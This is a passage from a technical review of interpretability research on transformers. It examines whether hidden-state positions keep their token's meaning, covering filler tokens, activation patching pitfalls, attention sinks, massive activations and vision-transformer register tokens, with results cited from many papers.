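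Greenblatt tested newer models in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025). The models had to answer maths problems without first writing out any reasoning. When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on 907 fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51%. Latin placeholder text raised accuracy by the same amount, and rows of dots by nearly as much.

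On generated arithmetic problems, with numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, the effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% |

The small gains for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3 could be due to chance. For Opus 4.5, stating the problem ten times raised accuracy to 59.8%, and counting to 100 helped almost as much. The meaning of the extra tokens therefore mattered little for this model.

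A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a plausible explanation of how filler tokens can help. They come after the problem, so the states at their positions can depend on it and contain intermediate results, which the final position then reads through attention. Filler before the problem wouldn't help in this way.

But Greenblatt changed only the prompt and left the states at the filler tokens to future work. Filler might also help by changing how the model interprets the task, and the drop for Gemini 3 Pro shows that filler can hurt performance. Patching the states at the filler positions with states from a different problem would directly test whether the model stores intermediate results there. If it does, its answer should change.

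### Where content words keep their role

The rhyme experiments are the clearest evidence for persistence, because 13 of the 14 models relied on the rhyme word rather than the line break. The word's position still had the causal effect even when a probe could find the rhyme elsewhere.

Tigges and colleagues found a circuit of nine attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to classify the sentiment of simple film reviews. Some of these heads collect the sentiment at the final word "movie", but the circuit also reads it directly from the adjective and the verb. Patching the circuit at the adjective and the verb reversed the predicted sentiment in 97% of cases.

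The state at a word's position can still be about that word after context changes what the state represents. In "Don't doubt it", the state at "doubt" starts with negative sentiment in GPT-2 Small and becomes positive within ten layers. Tigges and colleagues saw such reversals in 78 to 100% of 27 examples, depending on how they had found the sentiment direction. Labeling the later state with the usual meaning of "doubt" would be wrong, but the state would still describe that word in its context.

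Much of the information also moves only a short distance. A comma collects sentiment from the phrase just before it, the last piece of a name collects information from the rest of the name, and in Gemma-3-27B information about the rhyme moves two tokens forward, to the line break. Labelling a whole span, such as "John hates parties,", would avoid many of the errors from labelling single positions, but it would not cover the second "John", which receives information from a clause several sentences earlier.

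### Backup copies and self-repair

A patch may have little effect because the model has the same information somewhere else. Suppose John's attitude is available both at the words and at the comma. The loss of the original answer then depends on how the model combines the two copies:

| How the model uses the copies | Patch words | Patch comma | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds them | Half | Half | Full |
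| Either is enough | None | None | Full |
| It needs both | Full | Full | Full |

In the second case, patching each position separately would suggest that neither matters. Causal tracing would suggest that both do, since restoring either copy would recover the correct answer. Researchers therefore need to patch positions together as well as separately.

The results for Pythia-2.8b fit the first case, because the separate effects of 38% and 37% add up to the joint effect of 75%. But freezing attention prevents heads from attending to another copy instead, so the model may have more redundancy in ordinary use than this experiment suggests.

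Later layers can also compensate for damage done earlier in the model, which researchers call self-repair. Tigges and colleagues mention it as one reason their circuits may not account for all the models' performance. Jacopin observed a similar effect when changing the states involved in factual recall. Changes smaller than about 1.2 times the difference between the states for two facts mostly disappeared within one or two layers. A small intervention can therefore fail to change the output even at a position the model uses.

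A hidden backup copy of the rhyme is a less likely explanation for the rhyme results in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Patching the rhyme word worked throughout the layers, including those where the line break already contained the old rhyme. If the models had relied on that second copy, patching should have been less effective in those layers.

### States that no prompt would produce

Patching can create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. For example, the comma's activation from "John loves parties," may be placed after "John hates parties", while the attention weights still come from the second sentence. Replacing activations with noise, zeros or averages can produce even stranger states. A change in the output may then be caused by the disturbance rather than by the information under study.

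As controls, Ma and Rui replaced the state at the rhyme word with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These replacements produced the other rhyme rarely, if at all, so disturbance alone can't explain the effect of the matched state.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar control with rules. They changed a rule in the prompt, then injected the difference between the states under the original and changed rules. This restored the original behaviour in an average of 98% of cases across three models, compared with 15% for a mismatched injection.

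Even a well-controlled injection shows only that later layers can use information that a researcher puts there. Ma and Rui acknowledge that their results don't establish whether Gemma-3-27B reads the planned rhyme at the line break in ordinary runs. Removing the information there and checking whether rhyming gets worse would help answer this, although self-repair could hide the effect.

### Prompts whose positions do not line up

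Patching requires a rule for matching positions between prompts. If "John" is one token and another name is three, position five may be a comma in one prompt and part of a verb in the other. Tigges and colleagues avoided this by pairing film reviews with equal numbers of tokens, but words at the same position may still have different roles.

The problem is worse for automatic methods that search for circuits, meaning the smallest set of components and connections that perform a task. Many of these methods add up a connection's effects over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two resulting errors:

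- Cancellation: a connection that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another gets a total of 5 and looks unimportant.
- Overestimation: a connection that scores 10 at each of 15 positions gets 150 and outranks one that scores 100 at a single position.

They measured both errors in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must work out who receives a gift. Avoiding cancellation changed about 17% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 4% when they applied the same method to different samples of prompts. Avoiding overestimation gave almost the same figures.

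Their own method scores every connection separately at each position. Patching each one would take too long, so they estimate its effect with gradients:

estimated effect = (output in the other run − output in this run) · gradient of the result

For attention, the method separately estimates the effect of changing the copied content and of changing either of the two vectors that determine the attention weight. It can therefore detect a position that matters because it affects where the model attends, which a method that held the attention weights fixed would miss.

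Haklay and colleagues compare prompts of different lengths by dividing each one into spans whose roles match across prompts. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" could both be the subject of a sentence about how long something lasted. A language model can propose the spans, and it does better when it is also shown which tokens most affect the model under study. The resulting circuits matched the full model's answers with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored position.

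The choice of spans still affects the result. In a task about years, small circuits worked less well when all four digits of the starting year formed one span than when the first two and last two formed separate spans. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt. Because the method adds up the scores within a span, effects within it can still cancel. A span for "Space Needle" would also hide the special role of its last token.

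Even a result with perfect alignment may not apply to other text. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous token. In 150 samples of ordinary text, the head gave its largest attention weight to the previous token only 42% of the time.

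## Attention sinks: positions where the token hardly matters

Many attention heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, a position that matters little to the meaning of the text and is usually the first one. In the middle layers of many models, a sink's hidden state is nearly the same regardless of its input token, so sinks are the clearest exception to the assumption that positions keep the meaning of their input tokens.

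Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, discovered the effect while looking for an efficient way to run models on very long texts. A causal model caches what its heads may copy from earlier positions, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent entries. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, recount that this worked until the first few tokens dropped out of the cache, when the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens in the cache fixed the problem.

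The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one. When no token is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and the first position is available to every later one. Xiao and colleagues trained two small models, one with a special token added at the start of every text. That model needed only the special token in its cache to remain stable, while the ordinary model needed several initial tokens.

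Sinks take up a large share of a model's attention. In a 15-billion-parameter model measured by Qiu and colleagues (cited by Rizwan and colleagues), the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and reports sinks in many kinds of transformer. In BERT, for example, heads favour the markers that open or separate sentences.

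### How a position becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models:

1. A feed-forward block in an early layer adds extremely large values to a few coordinates of the state at the first position. These values are massive activations. In Qwen3-8B, this happens in the seventh of 36 layers.
2. The residual stream carries the large values forward. What later blocks add to the same coordinates is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.
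3. Before each attention block, the model rescales a copy of the state to a standard length. The few huge coordinates account for nearly all of the original length, so the others shrink to almost nothing. The rescaled states at all affected positions become nearly identical.
4. Each head computes a key from the rescaled state, and other positions' queries are matched against that key. Because the key hardly varies between texts, a head can learn queries that match it by default.
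5. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks add large values of the opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) shows the same rise and plateau. In Llama-3.2-3B, the vector at the first position has a length of 1.1 when it enters the network and about 594 by layer 5. Its length stays between 593 and 595 at every measured layer up to layer 20, then falls to 248 in the last layer. In the middle of the network, it is about 14 times as long as the vectors at ordinary positions.

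The feed-forward block can produce such large values because it multiplies two projections of its input together. For each affected coordinate k, Sun and colleagues approximate the output as

output in coordinate k ≈ λ(k) × (s · h)²

Here h is the rescaled state, s is a direction that all the affected coordinates share, and λ(k) is a large constant. Because the block squares the component along s, a state with ten times the component produces a hundred times the output, while most states have almost none and produce almost no output. The constants also fix the ratios between the affected coordinates, so massive activations have nearly the same pattern each time.

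### Why the first position and delimiters qualify

The first position in a causal model attends only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. Training can shape this map to push the state towards s.

Sun and colleagues tested this by putting each vocabulary item in the first position. The share of items that produced massive activations there ranged from 98.4% in Qwen2.5-7B to 99.93% in Qwen3-8B, but the same items rarely did so later in a text. Most of the items that didn't produce them in the first position were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values, probably because they seldom appeared in the training data.

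Delimiters such as full stops and newlines can also become attention sinks, by a process similar to the one at the first position. In early layers, their states are unusually long after rescaling, which makes many heads at each of these positions attend mostly to that position itself. The state then receives little context and moves towards s much as the first position's state does.

The first position also shows that the own-token share can be a poor guide to what a state represents. The share measures where the state came from, and at the first position it is 100% at every layer. Yet replacing the token there with almost any other hardly changes the state's direction.

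*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same uniformity in Qwen3-4B, which has no special start marker. The first token varied between inputs, but after the layer where the massive activation appeared, the state at the first position had nearly the same length and direction for every input.

### When the token does matter

In other models, the identity of the first token has a larger effect. Many models automatically put a start marker before the text, and some rely on it to form a sink. Ruscio and colleagues moved or replaced this marker in Llama-3.2-1B. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, separated the effect of the first token from that of its position. *House of Cards* (2024) and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) report on the marker's effect in Llama 2 and Gemma models.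 The results differ widely:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Set the first token's embedding to zero | 99.7% of the attention to the first position remains |
| GPT-2 | Give the first position the second one's position vector | 3% remains |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Replace the start marker with a random uncommon token | No head gives the first position more than 5% of its attention on average |
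| Llama-2-7B | Move the start marker behind the first full stop | The marker has no massive activation |
| Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | Omit the start marker | No massive activations |

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and the circuit behind its sink depends on the vector for position one. Llama and Qwen models have no such vectors, so they must form sinks in some other way.

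The result for Llama-3.2-1B is hard to reconcile with the vocabulary test by Sun and colleagues, in which nearly any first token produced massive activations. They tested larger models and measured activations, while Ruscio and colleagues measured attention. Neither difference obviously explains why a random first token would suppress the sink. Researchers therefore need to check whether the first token matters in each model, using the same start-marker setting as in their analysis.

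### Nearly equal states that remain distinct

A small example shows how states can become almost identical without losing their differences. Suppose two states have four coordinates each, with a massive activation in the first. The rescaling step, RMS normalisation, divides a state by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of coordinates, which is 2 here:

| | State A | State B |
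|---|---|---|
| In the residual stream | (1000, 3, −2, 1) | (1000, −4, 1, 2) |
| After rescaling | (2.000, 0.006, −0.004, 0.002) | (2.000, −0.008, 0.002, 0.004) |

The cosine similarity of the two states is 0.99997. Without the first coordinate it would be −0.70, so the two states point in largely opposite directions in the other three coordinates. A head that weights all four coordinates about equally will compute almost the same key from both states.

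But the states remain distinct, and a decoder can recover the original numbers by ignoring the first coordinate and multiplying the others by 500. The collapse is therefore compatible with the injectivity theorem, which requires only that the states of different prompts differ. The model also rescales only a copy of each state, so the residual stream keeps the original values. Once a late block cancels the 1,000, the two states are easy to tell apart again.

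But coarse rounding can erase the difference. Rounding each coordinate to the nearest hundred turns both states into (1000, 0, 0, 0). With only 4 bits per number, the steps have to be about this large to cover values up to 1,000. This is one reason massive activations make models harder to compress.

Ruscio and colleagues found that the output of some heads still depends on which token is at the sink. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 300 prompts that differed only in the first token, then examined heads in layer 5 that put nearly all their attention on that token. For each head, they took the direction in which its output varied most. The identity of the first token explained 91% of the variation along this direction for one head, 86% for another and 17% for a third.

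These percentages show what caused the variation but don't measure its size, and the calculation was too unstable to use in deeper layers. They are still direct evidence that a token can remain readable at a position that has already become a sink.

### Spikes without sinks, and sinks without spikes

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together, but models can have either without the other. Sun and colleagues trained a series of models with seven billion parameters, changing one part of the design or training each time. They measured the largest activation and the sink ratio, which indicates how common sinks are among a model's heads:

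| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Gate for each head, depending on the current state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One such gate for all heads together | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

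Sandwich normalisation also rescales each block's output before the model adds it to the residual stream, which limits how much a single block can add. It cut the largest activation by 86% and left the sinks nearly unchanged. Training only on predictions with a long context increased the largest activation tenfold but led to far fewer sinks. Perplexity hardly changed in either case.

Attention sinks and massive activations also form at different layers in a released model, Qwen3-8B. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, tested it on 50 prompts. They considered a sink formed at the first layer where at least half the heads sent more than 30% of their attention to the first position. Counting layers from zero, the sink formed at layer 3 for ten prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40. The massive activation appeared at layer 6 for all 50, so the sink came first in ten cases.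 However, they used a strict threshold for massive activations, and smaller outliers might have appeared earlier.

The gates in the table multiply a head's output by a number between zero and one:

gated output at t = gate(state at t) × ordinary output at t

A gate near zero switches the head off for that position. With a separate gate for each head, the model largely stopped using sinks. Fixed gates did little to reduce sinks because a head needs to be off for some tokens and on for others. A single gate shared by all heads reduced them only partly, which makes sense if different heads need to be off at different positions.

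Rizwan and colleagues summarise earlier work by Qiu and colleagues, who reported a similar pattern. Gating lowered attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. With a gate shared across heads, attention to the first token was still 30.1%. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the reduction in their own models, but these had only about a million parameters.

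### A null target or a place to store information?

The gating results support the view that a sink is a null target, a position to which a head can attend when it should contribute nothing. This works if the position's value vector is close to zero. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, calculate how short it has to be. If a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, its output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then

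length of the sink's value vector ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink, its output is no longer than 0.1, and no value vector is longer than 1, then the sink's value vector can have a length of at most 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, which is much shorter than the maximum of 1.

The null-target view also fits BERT, where the peak at the separator marker disappears in effective attention.

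The competing view is that models use sinks to store and distribute information. *Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes that when several tokens attend to the same sink, a head copies the same vector from it to each of them, and later layers can use this vector as a tag to treat the tokens as a group. In one head in layer 3, tokens clustered by which of two sinks they attended to, and the same clusters appeared in the residual stream in deeper layers. This shows that the tags persist, but not that later layers use them.

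The mechanism applies only to sinks that form later in a text, so a sink at the first position needs a different explanation. In a causal model, the first position can't store anything about later text.

For the same reason, one experiment by Ruscio and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. They trained probes to identify which of four topics a text was about, found that the probes did no better than chance at the positions receiving the most attention, and concluded that sinks do not collect content. But this result was to be expected at the first position, and it does not show what later sinks contain.

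Fesser and colleagues found evidence for both views in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. In DINOv2-G, one group of sinks, mainly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. Another group, mainly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length, and the heads added nearly the same vector to every position that attended to the sink. Fesser and colleagues call this broadcasting.

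They then changed the sinks to test whether they worked as expected:

- For sinks that looked like null targets, setting the value vector to zero made little difference. Giving the sink an ordinary value vector, or preventing other positions from attending to it, disrupted the final states.
- For sinks that looked like broadcasters, removing what they contributed changed the final states substantially.

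Adding gates eliminated the sinks that looked like null targets but increased the number of broadcasting ones. Both views can therefore be correct within the same model. A researcher can't distinguish the two kinds of sink from an attention map alone and has to look at the value vectors or intervene. Fesser and colleagues ran these tests only on vision models, so it remains unclear how common broadcasting is in language models.

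Some punctuation marks are sinks and others are summary positions, such as the commas where Pythia-2.8b stores sentiment. The two roles need not conflict, because massive activations occur at few delimiters. In the test sentences of *House of Cards*, Llama-2-7B had massive activations only at the first token and the first delimiter, and Llama-2-13B only at the first token. Later punctuation can therefore store information about the text. Even a delimiter with a massive activation could store such information in its other coordinates.

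### Sinks in newer architectures

Sinks remain common in recent models. Yang and Song examined eight, including Gemma 3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-27B, and observed sinks or sink-like states in all of them. The sinks varied more in when and where they appeared than those in older models.

GPT-OSS-20B alternates between full-attention layers, which can attend to the whole text, and sliding-window layers, which can attend only to nearby positions. Once the first position is outside the window, its attention weight in a sliding-window layer is zero by design. The sink seems to have disappeared in that layer's attention map, although heads in the next full-attention layer may still use it.

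Qwen3.6-27B is a hybrid model in which 16 of the 64 layers use full attention and the rest keep a running summary of the text, which takes less compute. Of 50 prompts of 256 tokens each, 11 had a sink at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 at layer 47 and none at layer 51. So finding a sink in one full-attention layer of this model is no reason to expect one in the next.

Massive activations in hybrid models also follow the placement of full-attention layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun et al., 2026) tested ten hybrids with one full-attention layer in every twelve. In at least 99.4% of cases, the activation at the main sink peaked immediately before a full-attention layer. With more full-attention layers, the peaks merged into a plateau like that of an ordinary transformer.

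The same organisation appears in 12 public models from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with up to 397 billion parameters. The peaks remain in Qwen3.5 even though its full-attention layers have gates. In the paper's own training runs, such gates made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them. The peaks also matter for performance, since deleting only the four largest coordinates at the input to each full-attention layer lowered average benchmark accuracy by 22 to 64% relative to normal operation.

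Kimi K3 combines gates with linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and accepts up to a million tokens. According to Rizwan and colleagues, its technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks, so we can't tell from the design alone whether the model has eliminated them.

Diffusion language models differ more. They start from a sequence of mask tokens and fill it in over many steps, and every position can attend to every other. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that sinks in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B often stay at one position for several steps and then move or vanish, but are more stable in MMaDA-8B. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that blocking attention to the strongest sinks does little harm to these models, whereas removing sinks can severely damage a causal model.

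In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the moving sinks have short value vectors, as the null-target view predicts. In LLaDA their average length was 2.36, compared with 7.60 for ordinary tokens, and in Dream it was 3.15, compared with 7.79. They then added a fixed token that could attend only to itself but that all other tokens could attend to. In a model with half a billion parameters, this raised accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 44.7% to 55.5%. The token worked about as well at the end of the text as at the start, so it didn't need to be first to act as a sink.

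### Effects on maps, averages and similarities

Sinks make attention maps misleading because the position that gets the most attention can contribute the least to the output. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first position, where the value vector has a length of 0.1, and 6% to "hates", where it has a length of 2. The first position contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the output, and "hates" contributes one of length 0.12. An attention map would make the first position look 15 times as important as "hates", although it contributes less. Methods that add or multiply attention weights across layers repeat this error at each layer.

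A single state can dominate an average over positions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the state at the first position has a length of about 594, compared with about 42 for a typical state. In a text of 100 tokens, the first position contributes a vector of length 5.9 to the average. If the other 99 states pointed in random directions, together they would contribute only about 42 × √99 / 100, or 4.2. Real states often share a direction, so they add up to more, but the first position still has far more than a hundredth of the influence.

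When every text begins with the same start marker, the marker's contribution to the average over tokens has a fixed direction and shrinks as the text gets longer. Its norm is about 12 in the average over 50 tokens and 3 in the average over 200. A probe trained on such averages could therefore learn to detect text length instead of the intended property.

Massive activations also distort measures of how states vary. A standard analysis finds the direction along which a set of states varies most, called the first principal component, and calculates its share of the total variation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this share with and without the first position, for texts of up to 128 tokens:

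| Model | All positions | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.24% | 91.25% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.79% | 8.69% |

GPT-2's states seem to lie close to a single line when all positions are analysed together, almost entirely because of one position. Gemma-2-2B doesn't show this effect, as expected, since it was found to have no massive activations without its start marker.

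Cosine similarity has the same weakness. Two sink states can have a similarity near one even if their input tokens are unrelated, as in the four-coordinate example. Averaging similarities over all positions mixes sinks with ordinary states.

Error measures can be equally misleading. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of features and then reconstructs the state from them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that first positions were by far the easiest to reconstruct when error was measured relative to the size of the state. But in the layers where these states were very large, replacing them with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions significantly more than doing the same at other positions. A reconstruction can get the huge coordinates almost right and still have an error that is large compared with the rest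 of the state.

### Which positions to exclude

Some researchers leave out special tokens when they collect hidden states. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, excluded start markers, end markers and padding. This is sensible for Gemma 2, because its massive activations depend on the start marker.

The same rule is not enough for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B without a start marker, the first principal component still accounted for 91.25% of the variation after the first position was left out, and excluding special tokens as well made no difference. Other positions, possibly delimiters, must also have had extreme states. Omitting the start marker doesn't solve the problem either. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) ran its main experiments without the marker and still found massive activations. Adding the marker left their locations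 unchanged in two Llama 2 models but moved some of them in Mixtral-8x7B.

Researchers could exclude sinks more reliably by measuring the length and largest coordinate of every state and removing the outliers, whatever their tokens. In hybrid and diffusion models, they would need to repeat this for each layer or step, because the sinks move. They would also need to report results with and without the excluded positions. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary states can't be expected to describe sinks, even though many heads in the model depend on them.

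## Register tokens: what vision transformers show

In a vision transformer, each token is a small square of the image called a patch, so each position corresponds to a place in the image. Researchers can therefore try to predict a patch's location and pixels from the hidden state at its position, which directly measures how much of the patch's content the position has lost. In many models, a few positions have lost much of this content and contain information about the whole image instead.

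The model receives the patches and a class token, an extra token with no image content whose final state usually serves as a summary of the image. Every position can attend to every other, so the first patch can collect information from the last.

### Outlier patches

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels. In the largest model, most final states had a length below 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. They call the patches at these positions outliers. The outliers began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, appeared only after a third of the training, and occurred only in the three largest of six model sizes.

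Outliers tended to be patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, such as plain background. To find out what their states contained, the researchers trained linear probes on them and on ordinary patches. For the classification tasks, each probe saw the state of a single patch:

| Probe | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
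| Average distance between guess and true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Pixel reconstruction (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Everyday objects, ImageNet (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft models (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car models (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

So a probe could usually identify the aircraft from a single patch that probably showed only background. These patches lost much of their local content but not all of it, since 22.8% accuracy is still far above chance. The pixel result probably understates the loss, because plain patches should be easier to reconstruct than detailed ones. As with language models, a linear probe may also miss information that is still there.

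Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their positions to store and process information about the whole image.

### Adding spare positions

Their remedy is to give the model register tokens, which are extra input tokens with no image content. The model learns their initial vectors during training, and users discard the tokens' final states. An earlier translation model, the Memory Transformer, used the same idea.

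Darcet and colleagues retrained three kinds of vision transformer with registers, and the outlier patches disappeared in all of them. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps. They used four in most experiments, which added less than 2% to the computation.

The register took over the outliers' role. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a probe identified aircraft with 73.3% accuracy from an outlier patch. In a DINOv2 model with one register, a probe reached 71.1% from the register. Accuracy from ordinary patches was about 15% in both models.

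Registers helped most with methods that rely on each state describing its own part of the image, such as LOST, an algorithm that finds objects by comparing patches. On a standard set of photographs, LOST's success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III, a model trained on labelled images. It fell slightly with OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%.

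### Moving an outlier to another patch

The probe results compare different patches, so some of the gap could come from what those patches show. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* by choosing where the outliers appear.

In the OpenCLIP model they studied most closely, outliers form in the feed-forward block of layer 6. Fewer than ten of its neurons, the block's individual units, were consistently far more active at the strongest outlier than at a random ordinary patch. The same neurons were active at the other outliers too, wherever these were in the image. Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons, and they use them to move outliers as follows:

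1. Average each neuron's activation at outlier positions over many images, and select the neurons with the highest averages in the layers leading up to the outliers. They selected ten for OpenCLIP.
2. In a new image, find each selected neuron's highest activation at any position.
3. Copy this value to the chosen position and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

The chosen patch then became an outlier and attracted the class token's attention, while the original outliers returned to normal. Editing random neurons didn't work, even with activations copied from the register neurons. The method also worked on DINOv2-L, using 45 neurons.

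The chosen position can also be an added token that starts as a vector of zeros. This "test-time register" makes retraining unnecessary. Linear probes on DINOv2-L classified ImageNet pictures with these accuracies:

| State given to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class token | 85.6% |
| Outlier patch | 84.5% |
| Test-time register | 84.5% |
| Trained register, in a separately trained model | 83.1% |
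| Central patch | 73.3% |

The central patch is a demanding comparison because photographs usually show their main object in the middle. The test-time register had no content of its own, so all the information the probe decoded from it must have come from other positions.

Another experiment tested whether becoming an outlier suppresses a patch's own content. CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, often misclassifies an object with the name of a different object written on it. Jiang and colleagues moved outliers onto the patches that contained the writing. The share of images that fooled the model fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they masked the writing in the image itself (7.6%).

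The writing was still in the input but had almost stopped affecting the answer. It may still be recoverable from the residual stream, just as a token's identity can be recovered at attention sinks in language models.

### Does the model use the information about the image?

Jiang and colleagues also set the register neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, and OpenCLIP's accuracy at matching ImageNet pictures to class names dropped by about 20%. Accuracy stayed at 71.3% when they moved the activations to a test-time register instead. The model therefore needs the large activations at some position, but which position hardly matters.

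A vision transformer may not need the information about a particular image that a probe finds in its registers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports an experiment on four DINOv2 models that replaced every register's state at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, even though the averages contain no information about the current image. This suggests that registers work mainly as fixed biases, adding the same vectors for every image. That would also explain the 20% drop from zeroing the neurons, which removes the bias along with any information about the image.

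Fesser and colleagues found a similar pattern in a DINOv2 model with registers, where most register sinks looked like null targets and a smaller group looked like broadcasters. When they replaced the value vector of a broadcasting sink, using one from a different image had much less effect than using an ordinary value vector. Most of what these sinks broadcast is therefore the same for every image.

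This is a clear case of information that can be recovered at a position but is mostly unused there, at least for classification. Other tasks may use more of it. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) argues that registers contain valuable information that the class token doesn't capture, and recommends keeping them instead of discarding them.

### How general the effect is

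Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the probe experiments on six models. In each, they counted the longest 2% of states as outliers:

| Model | Position accuracy: ordinary / outlier | Pixel error: ordinary / outlier | ImageNet accuracy: ordinary / outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
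| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% / 13.4% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

The original finding is well supported for DINOv2-G. In OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, outliers also had less pixel information and more information about the whole image. But position was hard to read from any patch in these two models, so they provide little evidence that outliers lose position information. DINOv2-S has no true outliers, and its states with the largest norms were only slightly better than the others for classification.

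Size alone doesn't decide whether a model has outliers. OpenCLIP-B is much smaller than OpenCLIP-H but had at least as many.

Swin and PVT differ more because they merge patches in stages. PVT probably gets a perfect score for position because its final grid has only 49 positions, so the longest 2% is about one per image. If that one is always in the same place, a probe can give the right answer without using the state.

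Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that some patches in DINOv2-L dominated the attention map although their states were not unusually long. The original paper had treated high attention and long states as the same thing. Because they can occur separately, an attention map is not a reliable way to find outliers.

Researchers also can't identify outliers from the patch itself. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cropped each image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch in each direction. The overlapping patches had identical pixels, but the outliers often moved to different patches. For one CLIP model, the class token's attention to outliers shifted by an average of 4.4 patches between the crops, compared with 1.3 for its attention to other patches. Whether a patch keeps its own meaning therefore depends on the rest of the image and on where the patch falls in the grid.

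### Do registers and outliers contain the same things?

The probes on large DINOv2 models gave similar accuracies for registers and outlier patches, which suggests that the two hold similar information. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of state and found that register features mostly matched high-level concepts, while outlier features mostly matched textures and backgrounds. Removing the five most active features from the registers lowered the similarity between the original and altered patch states by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for the outliers.

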